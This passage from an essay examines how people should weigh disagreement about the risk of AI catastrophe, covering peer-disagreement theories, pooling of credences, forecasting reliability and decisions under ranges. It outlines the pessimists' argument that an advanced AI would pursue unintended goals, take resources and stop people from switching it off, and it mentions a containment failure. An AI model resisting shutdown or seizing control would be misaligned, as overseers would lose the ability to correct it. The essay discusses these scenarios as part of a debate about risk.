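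Independence matters because averaging people's judgments doesn't reduce the errors they all share. Lewis points out that when people guess the number of sweets in a jar, the average of ten guesses typically has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has about a tenth. The error shrinks because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel.

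The correlation between two people's errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If n people are equally reliable and any two of them have errors with correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. For ten people and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.8 independent people. Adding more people hardly helps, since at that correlation even a thousand would count for slightly less than two.

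Pessimists could easily share an error, because many of them rely on the same few arguments, such as instrumental convergence. If ten people learned that argument from one another and all missed the same flaw in it, all ten are wrong. They still count for more than one person, since each could have rejected the argument, but how much more depends on how critically they checked it. If each would always accept a sound argument and would accept an unsound one nine times in ten, their ten acceptances together multiply the odds that the argument is sound by about 2.9. A single tougher reader, who would also always accept a sound argument but would accept an unsound one only a third of the time, multiplies the odds by 3.

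An onlooker therefore learns little by counting signatures on either side. It is more useful, though much harder, to find out how many separate lines of reasoning led people to their view.

### When agreement should make people bolder

If two judges are independent, though, combining their views can leave both with a stronger view than either started with. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy and illustrate it with an example from Christensen. A doctor works out a drug dosage and, allowing for her own mistakes, is 97% confident in it. An equally good colleague works it out separately and is 96% confident in the same dosage. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, which seems wrong because her colleague's agreement should make her more confident.

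Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", which multiplies people's odds together. The doctor's odds are about 32 to 1 and her colleague's are 24 to 1, so the combined odds are about 776 to 1, or about 99.9%. Two judges who are each 80% confident that horse A won would both move to 94%. The simple form of the rule is meant for equally reliable people whose evidence is completely independent, and Easwaran and colleagues offer it as a shortcut rather than a law. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, show that if your revised opinion will also affect your opinions on other matters, Upco is the only standard rule under which it doesn't matter whom you consult first.

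Two pessimists who both put the risk at 20% would become less worried if they simply multiplied their odds, because 1 to 4 multiplied by itself is 1 to 16, or about 6%. This rule treats 50% as the neutral starting point, so it counts any lower number as evidence against the claim. Few people would start at 50% for an unprecedented disaster. Suppose instead that both pessimists started at 1%, and each then found separate evidence that raised her credence to 20%. Combining their evidence should make them more worried. Each body of evidence multiplied the odds by about 25, so the two together take the odds from 1 to 99 up to about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

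So two people who agree on 20% could support anything from 6% to 86%, depending on where they started. If they were both looking at the same evidence, they should stay at 20%. AI seems closest to this case, since most of the arguments are public and most participants have read them. The simple rule would give our original pessimist and optimist 0.03%, which is lower than even the optimist's own figure, and that is a good reason not to use it for them.

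*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that laypeople can sometimes use Upco to resolve disagreements between experts. To use it in the AI dispute, a layperson would need to know how much of the two experts' evidence overlaps and what prior probabilities they started with, which experts on either side don't usually state.

### Does conciliation leave anyone with convictions?

Elga raises an objection to his own view. On any hard question, people you respect hold many different positions. If you give each of their views as much weight as your own, it seems you must suspend judgment about politics, philosophy and nearly everything else worth arguing about, which critics call spineless.

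Carter, in *On Behalf of Controversial View Agnosticism*, accepts much of this result but argues that it is less bad than it sounds. He thinks we should not hold beliefs where experts are split roughly evenly on the central questions of a subject, such as the treatment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. But there are attitudes weaker than belief. A student who has ruled out two of the four answers to an exam question and leans slightly toward B suspects that B is right without believing it. She would not be surprised to be wrong, but if she has to answer, she should choose B rather than toss a coin. Carter thinks that suspicions like hers can guide action and be part of who a person is, much as beliefs can.

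For AI, I think the objection has less force to begin with, because the pessimist at 20% already agrees with the optimist that a catastrophe probably won't happen. She may have to give up her conviction that the danger is large enough to justify a step with serious downsides, such as halting the development of a new model. She might well keep that conviction if she moves to 10%. If she moves to 1.7%, it depends on how serious the downsides are. Either way, she can still suspect that the argument for danger is sound.

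Conciliation would change the optimist's position more than the pessimist's. He could reasonably treat a 0.12% risk as a distraction from more pressing problems, but not a 10% risk. In this dispute, at least under averaging, conciliation makes the relaxed party much more alarmed, which counts against the worry that it turns people with bold opinions into cautious moderates.

A blog post called *Epistemic modesty* raises another version of this worry. If one well-placed dissenter can move you from 80% to 50%, the opinions of billions of other people should outweigh your own, and nobody could ever rationally defy a consensus. A partial answer is that most of those people did not form their opinions independently. There is also no consensus on AI catastrophe, so someone who gives weight to everybody ends up somewhere in the middle of a very wide range.

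Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, discusses a more technical problem. Not all philosophers accept the equal weight view, so anyone who accepts it seems bound to lower her confidence in it. Lewis answers that we should be modest about everything except modesty itself. He admits that this is inelegant, but points out that many other theories also run into trouble when people apply them to themselves. His exception looks ad hoc, but the objection gives the pessimist no reason to think she is a better judge than the optimist. If she is only half convinced by the equal weight view, she should presumably still move part of the way.

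### Do the two sides share enough to be peers?

Elga answers the charge of spinelessness by arguing that we have fewer peers than we think. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of politics, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants and whether rights are basic to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she does not expect Beth to be right about it, and Beth is not her peer on that question.

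One could object that Ann should set aside the whole cluster of questions and ask whether Beth is a peer about all of them together. Elga replies that Ann would then have too little of her outlook left to hold a definite opinion about Beth's judgment in ethics, so the equal weight view would give no verdict. But if Ann and Beth agreed about most of politics and differed only on abortion and a few related questions, Ann would have enough of her outlook left to judge Beth by, and might well have to give Beth's view serious weight.

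Some of the people who disagree about AI risk look like the second pair. The experts and superforecasters in the 2026 surveys differed mainly over whether a serious accident or attack would grow into a catastrophe. Two people who agree about most of what comes before that step have some common ground from which to judge each other. Hinton and LeCun are closer to Ann and Beth, since they disagree about how AI will improve, whether it will get out of control and what counts as a warning sign.

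Elga accepts an uncomfortable consequence of his reply, which is that you defer most to people who already agree with you on related questions. He stresses that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that people rarely agree with their own camp about everything. Even so, pessimists and optimists could each use his reasoning to disqualify nearly everyone on the other side. Lewis is stricter, and thinks it is dangerous to lower your opinion of someone's judgment because they disagree with you about the subject. A crank who is sure that mathematicians have made an elementary mistake about infinity can use the same method to conclude that they all have poor judgment.

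Sherman argues in *Unconfirmed Peers and Spinelessness* that people who can't tell whether their opponents are peers may stay confident, at least in some situations, if they can find justifiable reasons to think their opponents less credible. This sensibly requires the pessimist to find something wrong with the optimist's judgment, such as a poor forecasting record or a lack of relevant knowledge. Whether either side can do so is a factual question.

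She also doesn't need to be sure that the optimist is her peer before she moves toward his view. Suppose that, setting aside her own reasoning about AI, she would have given him a one in four chance of being the better judge, and so gives his view a quarter of the weight. A weighted average then moves her from 20% to 15%, and a weighted geometric mean moves her to about 6%. To stay at exactly 20%, she would have to give his opinion no weight.

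## The case for keeping one's own assessment

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006) that the pessimist may sometimes keep her estimate of the risk unchanged, even if she considers the optimist her equal. On his view, what she should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If she has examined the evidence thoroughly and judged it correctly, the optimist's disagreement alone gives her no good reason to change her estimate.

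Kelly accepts that people should often defer, because the other person may have evidence they lack, have studied the shared evidence more carefully, or be less biased. Peers have no such advantage over each other, so the pessimist needs another reason to favour her own verdict. Kelly answers that two equally skilled chess players don't always draw, and sometimes one wins decisively. Similarly, the pessimist can think she judged the evidence better this time without thinking she is the better judge in general.

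He also suspects that people who give weight to a peer's opinion count the same evidence twice. An insurer charges teenagers more because teenagers as a group drive more recklessly, but if it could observe how a particular teenager drives, it would learn nothing more from his age. Similarly, the optimist's opinion is useful to someone who hasn't seen his evidence, but it seems to add nothing for the pessimist, who has. Lewis made nearly the opposite complaint about Adam and the oak tree, that Adam would count his own reading of the leaves twice if he went back to them.

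Kelly did not think the double-counting argument was decisive. The comparison with the insurer is imperfect because the insurer can see how the teenager drives, whereas the pessimist can only estimate what the evidence about AI supports. The optimist's opinion is some evidence that her estimate is wrong.

### Kelly's later view

Four years later, Kelly accepted this point in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010). He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time. Each independently says that it is unsound. The proof is valid, but it would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain of it. If the whole series of verdicts should lower her confidence, the first should already lower it a little. Otherwise, each later verdict could also leave her confidence unchanged, and she could end as confident as she began.

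Kelly calls his new position the total evidence view. On this view, two peers who have compared their judgments should consider both the original evidence and the fact that each of them judged it as they did. In Kelly's main example, you give a claim a 20% probability and I give it 80% on the same evidence, which in fact supports 20%. Under the equal weight view, we should both move to 50%. Kelly agrees that you should move up somewhat, but he finds it implausible that you should move as far as I do, since only I made a mistake.

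He gives no formula. If the total evidence supports 30%, you move 10 points, I move 50, and we both end up at 30%. On the later view, then, we should still come to agree, but the number we agree on may be much closer to one of our first estimates than to the other, and which one depends on the original evidence.

Kelly's other main argument concerns people who broadly agree. Suppose two colleagues have evidence that supports only 30%, but one says 70% and the other 90%. If they split the difference, they settle on 80%, and the equal weight view implies that they should now believe it. A badly supported opinion would have become reasonable just because they told each other their estimates. A defender of equal weight can reply that splitting the difference is necessary but doesn't guarantee a reasonable result when people start with a mistake. Kelly objects that in the first example you and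 I would then both hold 50% on identical evidence, yet only you would be reasonable. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* still holds, against Kelly, that even the person who was right at the start should give a peer's view equal weight.

How far the correct party should move depends on how strong the original evidence is compared with the evidence from other people's opinions. A valid proof is very strong evidence, so one doubter should barely reduce confidence in it. The printed bill is also strong enough evidence to justify dismissing a friend's claim that each diner owes $450. But Kelly thinks the opinions of enough independent peers can outweigh almost any original evidence.

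Nobody can check the arguments about AI catastrophe line by line like a proof, and many of the experts learned their views from one another. On Kelly's later view, a participant therefore has less justification for standing firm than his examples might suggest, but she also has reason not to give too much weight to a long list of experts.

### Holding firm as a pessimist

Yudkowsky and Soares take a position close to Kelly's early one. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* recommends that readers assess both sides' arguments and treat any explanation of why the disagreement persists as an afterthought. Yudkowsky and Soares think the quality of the arguments is mostly evident from the arguments themselves, and they complain that the scientists who dismiss the danger offer little counterargument. They also see the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature.

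To hold firm in this way is to rely on an argument. In outline, theirs goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies grow their systems by training them, and they do not understand how the resulting systems work inside.
2. Someone will use such methods to build an AI that is far more capable than people.
3. That AI will have goals its makers did not intend, because nobody can reliably choose the goals of a system they don't understand.
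4. Those goals will give it reasons to take resources that people need and to stop people from switching it off.
5. It will succeed, and people will not get a second try.

Therefore, AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

Few people dispute the first premise. Suppose a reader assigns a probability to each of the other four, assuming each time that the earlier ones are true. If she gives each 90%, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. At 50% each it is about 6%, and at 20% each it is 0.16%, close to the figure from the optimists in the adversarial collaboration. These numbers cover only this route to catastrophe, so her total should be somewhat higher. Moderate disagreements about the premises can therefore produce an enormous disagreement about the conclusion.

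A steadfast pessimist thinks that LeCun's dissent matters only if he can show her what is wrong with one of the premises. If he says that AI will improve too gradually for the fifth premise to hold, she should weigh that argument, but she should not lower her estimate further just because LeCun is the one making it.

Someone who accepts a premise that many experts reject may be missing something. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) says that how likely this is depends on whether anybody gains by correcting the experts' mistakes. Anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money from it, and their trades help to correct the price. So when Yudkowsky's hunch conflicts with short-term share prices, he trusts the prices.

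He contrasts this with Japan's central bank, which he believed was creating far too little money. The bank's governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and an outsider who knew better could neither change the policy nor profit from the knowledge. A costly mistake could therefore last for years, and an amateur who read the right economists could reasonably believe he had found one. Soon afterwards, the bank's new leaders set out to double the money supply. The economy, which had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3%.

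This example is weaker support for trusting oneself than it may seem. Growth after a change of policy doesn't prove that the policy caused it, and Yudkowsky says he picked the example because it suits his case. Nobel laureates had also criticized the bank, so he was siding with some experts against others. He also admits to worse judgments, such as endorsing a contrarian theory of obesity and losing a bet because AI improved faster than he expected. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2017) reasonably asks that people who claim to detect such institutional failures have decent evidence that they are better than average.

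Forecasts of AI catastrophe resemble the central bank more than the stock market. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and an optimist who is right may wait decades for recognition. Expert opinion on the subject could therefore stay wrong for a long time, either too relaxed or too alarmed. Yudkowsky's test gives pessimists and optimists the same reason not to be intimidated by experts who disagree with them. The book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, rejects both modesty and immodesty as rules of thumb, because people who use either to fix a real bias tend to overcorrect.

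### Holding firm as an optimist

The leading optimists are just as steadfast, but they object to the kind of argument pessimists use. They think a long theoretical argument without data deserves little weight, no matter how many people accept it. LeCun starts from how engineers build and adjust present systems. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the idea of AI improving itself at an accelerating rate rests on strong assumptions about growth, for which its defenders have given too little evidence. One reason to doubt those assumptions is that improvements often get harder to find as a field advances.

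The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they doubt that organizations will trust a system with critical decisions before it has proved reliable in less critical ones. One can put the optimists' shared case like this:

1. When an argument about the future depends on several steps that nobody has tested, it deserves little weight.
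2. The argument for AI catastrophe depends on such steps, including a machine that takes control despite people's efforts to stop it.
3. The number of people who find these steps convincing does not test them.
4. Without that argument, the best guide is the history of other powerful technologies, which spread gradually and gave people time to find faults and fix them.

Therefore, the chance of an AI catastrophe is low.

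The argument depends on its fourth premise more than it may seem to. If we ignore a weak argument for catastrophe, we return to the probability we would have assigned without it, which is low only if we have some other reason to start low. A pessimist can answer that earlier technologies didn't pursue goals, so their history is a poor guide to AI. She can also challenge the second premise by pointing to the Hugging Face attack. LeCun replies that the containment was to blame. This protects the premise, but it shows that the two sides can also disagree about what counts as data.

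A steadfast optimist will reconsider if someone tests one of the disputed steps and it holds, but not because another 300 scientists sign a statement. Yudkowsky and Soares could hardly object to this policy, since they also tell people to look at the reasons before looking at who accepts them.

### Both sides can say this

Each camp has an argument it finds convincing and an explanation of what the other camp is doing wrong. The pessimist says that she has weighed the evidence correctly and so may keep her view, and the optimist says the same. The symmetry objection is that at least one of them is mistaken, and a mistaken assessment feels just like a correct one to the person who holds it. Yudkowsky reports hearing a version of this objection from someone in Oxford, who said that if you conclude a person's standards are poor because they said something that seems wrong to you, they can conclude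 the same about you.

Kelly replies that the two people may feel the same but differ in how justified they are. Someone who reasons well usually believes the conclusion because she recognizes that the evidence supports it, and this recognition also gives her some justification for thinking that she has judged correctly. Someone who reasons badly only seems to recognize such support. If so, the person who judged the evidence correctly has better grounds for trusting herself, and conciliationists cannot assume that the two are equally justified.

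Kelly uses this to answer Elga, who argued that disagreeing with a friend a hundred times shouldn't by itself make you sure that you're the better judge. Elga was arguing against a policy of always favouring yourself by some fixed amount, and Kelly rejects that policy too. But he thinks disagreements can sometimes rightly change your opinion of a peer. Suppose you meet a sensible person in a seminar, and over the following weeks his arguments seem flimsy and his answers to objections seem to miss the point. You may reasonably stop considering him your peer, provided his answers really are weak and you aren't too dogmatic to see their merits.

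This is close to what has happened between the camps. Yudkowsky and Soares have heard the optimists' answers and find them weak, and the optimists say much the same about the pessimists' evidence. By Kelly's standard, one camp may be entirely right to think less of the other. Kelly admits it might be very difficult to tell from the inside whether you are in that position.

So Kelly's reply helps us judge whether the pessimist's belief is reasonable, but it is much less help to her in deciding what to do. Imagine a hundred pairs of equally good judges, each pair split over a yes-or-no question, who are all told to stand firm if they weighed the evidence correctly. Nearly all of them will stand firm, and half will be wrong. Kelly can correctly say that those hundred people failed to follow the advice, but they were trying to follow it and had no way to notice that they had failed.

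A participant can still look for signs that she is the one who judged correctly. She could return to the weakest step of her argument after a month and see whether it still convinces her, or try to state the optimist's objection in a form he would accept. If she had never considered his objection, she should trust her original assessment less. If he has misunderstood one of her premises, she can discount his objection to it. Most conciliationists would also let her use this kind of evidence. But if she is unsure whether she judged correctly, she can't use the extra allowance that Kelly makes for the person who did.

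### Why this gives an onlooker so little

Kelly wrote his early defence of steadfastness from the point of view of someone inside the dispute, who can see what she thinks is the other person's mistake. A legislator who can't follow the arguments knows only that Hinton and LeCun disagree. He can't act on the advice to believe whoever weighed the evidence correctly, because he can't tell who did.

Kelly himself says that when the only relevant thing you know is what a group of your peers think, you should give each opinion equal weight. The same seems right for an onlooker choosing between experts he has no reason to rank. The total evidence view and the equal weight view agree here, so the main debate between Kelly and Elga makes no difference to the onlooker.

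Most non-experts can assess a little of the debate. A reader may notice that a speaker has changed the subject or left out a premise, even if she could never judge whether an AI could seize power. But she can easily mistake a fluent argument for a strong one, and the more technical the disputed step is, the less weight her impression should carry against the experts' views.

Yudkowsky was not a professional economist when he criticized the Bank of Japan. He relied on bloggers whose earlier predictions he had seen come true, after checking their logic as well as he could. A non-expert following the AI dispute can try to do the same, but nobody yet has a record of correct forecasts about AI catastrophes.

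## The case for giving no single probability

Conciliation and steadfastness both leave a participant with a single probability. But when informed people's estimates differ so widely, an onlooker could conclude that nobody knows enough to give a usable one. In that case the pessimist's 20% and the optimist's 0.12% are both guesses, and their average is also a guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, defend this view for government decisions. They don't object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events, and they are happy for researchers and companies to forecast AI risk. But a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, has to justify the restriction to those people. Narayanan and Kapoor think an expert's probability can justify a restriction only if it is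 based on past cases, a reliable theory or the expert's track record, and they find all three lacking.

### Where a trustworthy number could come from

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Such a set of past cases is called a reference class, and forecasters can often find a tolerable one even for unusual political events. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused are no better a guide because, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, there are too few to establish a trend.

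Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used reference classes to estimate the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them. He concludes that there is a case for concern that doesn't rest on speculation. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls the risk pure fantasy, but the top of his range is nearly 1,700 times the bottom, so the range is little help in choosing a single probability.

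A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people might lose control of AI. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, their assumption only helps predict when AGI will arrive.

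A forecaster who can't explain her estimate might still deserve trust if her earlier forecasts were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to AI catastrophes, any more than it would to alien landings. They also argue that a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If they forecast different events, ranging from nearly impossible to nearly certain, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better score under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of grading forecasts. Under the Brier score, another standard rule, each would need to make about a trillion.

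I think this example makes the problem look worse than it is. Most of the events in it are not rare, so the two scores differ mainly because of luck. Someone trying to show that the second forecaster is wrong would ask him only about rare events. If he gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, that would count heavily against him, because it would happen only about 5% of the time if 1% were right. Long waits don't always prevent scoring either. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, up to 25 years ahead, on matters such as the spread of nuclear weapons.

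The harder problem is that a good score on nuclear proliferation might not carry over to AI takeover. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who ran the 2022 tournament, acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that there are limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events.

### How the wording changed the answers

The tournament's organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates who had not taken part. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'.

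The researchers then asked the same group again in a different format. They showed people ten examples of known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median for human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000, and news about AI didn't cause the change.

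It is hard to say which answer was closer to what people thought. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that people mostly treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked about them. That would make 2% too high. But the examples may have pulled people's answers too low. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the study, describes a follow-up in which the researchers removed the lowest examples and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. The researchers had also introduced the odds format and the examples together, so nobody can tell which mattered more.

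Karger also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the risk of extinction at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic. People can evidently use the same word for very different probabilities, and a politician who reads "15%" has to turn it back into a word before acting on it.

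As of September 2024, the researchers had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. Experts have usually thought about AI risk before anyone surveys them, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, so the format would probably affect both groups less. But even an effect a thousandth as strong would change an estimate by a factor of 600, more than the ratio between 20% and 0.12%.

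Despite this result, Karger has some hope, because researchers can test question formats on risks whose size they know. He asked his interviewer how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. One person's guess proves very little, and Karger himself says that AI extinction, unlike stings, has no statistical record. Still, such tests could show which formats distort small probabilities the most.

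### Low confidence, a range, or no view at all

Someone who says "I don't know how likely it is" could mean, among other things, that she has a number but holds it with low confidence. You should give heads 50% both for a coin you know to be fair and for a coin whose bias could be anything. But if each coin then lands heads three times in a row, you should stay at 50% for the fair coin and move to 80% for the other. Low confidence therefore affects how much she should learn from new evidence, but makes no difference to a single bet today.

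She might instead hold a range, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. Someone with a range from 0.12% to 20% does not think any number in it is the best one. If she thought the two ends equally likely to be right, she could average them and get a single number again, 10.06%. She is like a committee whose members each hold a different credence. The committee has a firm opinion only where all the members agree, for example that a catastrophe is less likely than not.

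You can still update a range on new evidence by updating each probability in it separately. The accident in the earlier example about averaging would move the range to between 0.48% and 50%. But a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so if the range includes zero, its lower end can never rise.

Or she might suspend judgement on how probable a catastrophe is, without even claiming that the probability lies between 0.12% and 20%.

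Aryeh Englander, who was writing a doctoral thesis on AI risk, says in *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* that he really doesn't know how plausible the catastrophic risks are. People who know far more than he does disagree with one another, and his own view changes with whatever he is reading at the time. If he had to give numbers, he would say there is a 5% to 95% chance that AI will match people at tasks such as strategic planning and scientific research within 10 to 40 years. If such AI arrives, he would put the chance of a permanent catastrophe between 0.1% and 95%. Multiplying the two low estimates together, and then the two high ones, gives an overall range of 0.005% to about 90%.

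This sounds almost like suspended judgement, but Englander leans toward thinking both chances are large enough to take seriously. He also asks how we should make decisions if we can't use numbers at all.

### A decision with a range

Suppose a government can adopt a policy that would halve the risk of an existential catastrophe. Let everything the catastrophe would destroy be worth 100 units, and let the policy's cost be measured in the same units. Halving the risk is worth 0.06 units if the risk is 0.12%, and 10 units if it is 20%. So a government whose credence ranges from 0.12% to 20% should adopt the policy if it costs less than 0.06 units and reject it if it costs more than 10.

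If a catastrophe kills all eight billion people and we count only their lives, the lower threshold of 0.06 units is as bad as nearly five million deaths, so even the optimist should accept great expense to halve the risk. Most real safeguards would reduce it by much less. If a measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, the thresholds fall to 0.0012 and 0.2 units.

Now suppose that the measure halves the risk and costs 1 unit. The table shows the expected loss in units, including this cost.

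| | If the risk is 0.12% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the measure | 1.06 | 11 |
| Do nothing | 0.12 | 20 |

A cautious rule is to compare the worst figure for each option. The worst figure is 11 with the measure and 20 without it, so the government adopts the measure. Under this rule, the government would accept any price below 10 units, as would a pessimist who put the risk at 20%.

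A permissive rule allows any option that is best at some credence within the range. Doing nothing is best at 0.12% and adopting the measure is best at 20%, so the government may do either. The same is true at every price between 0.06 and 10 units. The government therefore needs some other reason to choose, such as fairness, public support or how easily it could reverse the measure later.

There are rules between these two. For example, a government could minimize its largest possible regret, which is how much worse it does than if it had known the true risk. It would then pay up to 5.03 units, the same as if it had averaged the two estimates to get 10.06%.

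### Does every decision imply a probability?

A critic can object that the government can't really avoid having a number. If a measure that costs 1 unit is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 2%, a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that. It might as well say so and let people challenge the figure. The permissive rule also seems to allow foolish behaviour. The government could refuse to pay 1 unit to halve the risk on Monday, then pay 9 units for the same measure on Tuesday. Each choice is best at some credence in the range, but together they waste 8 units.

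A defender of ranges can answer the second point by applying the permissive rule to the whole series of choices. No single credence would justify refusing at 1 and then paying 9, so the rule would forbid that combination. But then a government that refuses on Monday has to act from then on as if the risk were below 2%, unless it learns something new. Its choices gradually narrow the range even though its evidence stays the same. I don't find this absurd, because two governments with the same evidence could reasonably start with different policies and each be consistent afterwards.

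A decision depends on more than a probability. A jury may acquit a defendant it believes is probably guilty, because the law sets a high bar for punishing people. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that those who want to limit people's freedom by restricting AI must prove their case, and they recommend policies that do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". This test is demanding, because a measure whose only benefit was to prevent an AI catastrophe would fail it unless it did almost no harm. The comparison with a jury is also weaker when a government is deciding whether to fund safety research, which hardly limits anyone's freedom.

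Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Englander questioned this in a comment on their essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. If nobody can estimate the risk, he replied, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident about what a restriction would do to it. He agrees that governments should favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asks whether those policies should also help if the risk is high. His reply seems right to me, at least for anyone who rejects the pessimist's number because nobody has a reliable one.

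Molly Hickman, who worked on the 2022 tournament and then for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends stating beliefs as probabilities. Her paper *a case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that this makes forecasters accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good reason to ask for numerical forecasts for the next few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. It is a weaker reason to rely on a probability of extinction, because nobody will ever be able to score it.

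I think the more serious difficulty with using a range is where its ends come from. The 0.12% and 20% are themselves forecasts from two small, hand-picked groups. If the government used Englander's range instead, the thresholds for halving the risk would be 0.0025 and 45 units, and the permissive rule would exclude very little. To get a narrower range, the government has to decide that some forecasters deserve less attention than others, which is the judgement it hoped to avoid by not choosing a single number.

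## Whether either side is the better judge

A government would need some way of comparing forecasters to decide which to trust. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Like the onlooker, this layperson has no opinions on the subject that he trusts enough to check the experts against. A participant can rate her opponents by how often they agree with her, as Ann does with Beth in Elga's example, but Goldman looks for evidence that someone without a view of their own can use. He considers the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials, interests and track records.

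### Arguments, numbers and credentials

Onlookers can rarely tell whether an expert's technical claims are true, but they can sometimes tell whether the expert has answered an opponent. If one expert answers every point and the other answers none, Goldman thinks onlookers may infer that the first knows more, even if they can't judge the answers. Goldman warns that a skilled debater can sound better informed than she is. This test doesn't help much with AI, because each side has replies to the other's main points.

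Counting the experts on each side raises the problem of independence again. Under Goldman's test, a second expert's agreement with the first should raise our confidence in a claim only if he is more likely to agree with her when the claim is true than when it is false. If he would agree 80% of the time either way, his agreement adds nothing. If he would agree 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% when it is false, his agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true.

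In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. The principle could fail if people are good at choosing which experts to follow, because their choice is then some evidence that the expert they follow is reliable. For AI, counting would be inconclusive even among independent experts, because AI researchers' estimates vary so widely.

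Credentials don't show which side is the better judge. Hinton and Bengio, who warn of catastrophe, share a Turing Award with LeCun, who doesn't, and building neural networks is a different skill from predicting their effects on the world. Goldman distinguishes the main questions of a field from secondary questions, such as what the evidence is and how prominent researchers have reacted to it. Someone who knows the debate thoroughly can answer the secondary questions and still be wrong about the main ones, so this knowledge makes her an expert only in a weak sense. Many people are experts on AI catastrophe in this sense, but it is much less clear that anyone is an expert in the stronger sense, which requires many true beliefs about the subject itself.

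Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. People won't know until 2100 who was right about AI this century, but they can already check some smaller predictions.

### Three groups an onlooker might defer to

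Superforecasters have the best general record. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, they distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The economist Matt Clancy preferred superforecasters' estimates to domain experts' when he studied the dangers of biological research in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He noted that people who gave catastrophe a lower probability were better at predicting other participants' forecasts, and that people who gave it a high probability showed signs of a general bias toward pessimism. He also cited evidence about track records, which he called scant, such as superforecasters having done better than academics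 at estimating the likely range of development programmes' effects. Clancy admits that this is very different from forecasting a biological catastrophe over a century.

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that forecasting skill carries over to AI has some support. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, reviews evidence that such skill doesn't always transfer between subjects, but it also notes that specialists often forecast poorly even in their own fields. AI forecasting systems have had a similar problem with different types of question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how the economy would do if a particular party won an election. The question of how dangerous AGI would be if somebody built it is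 also conditional.

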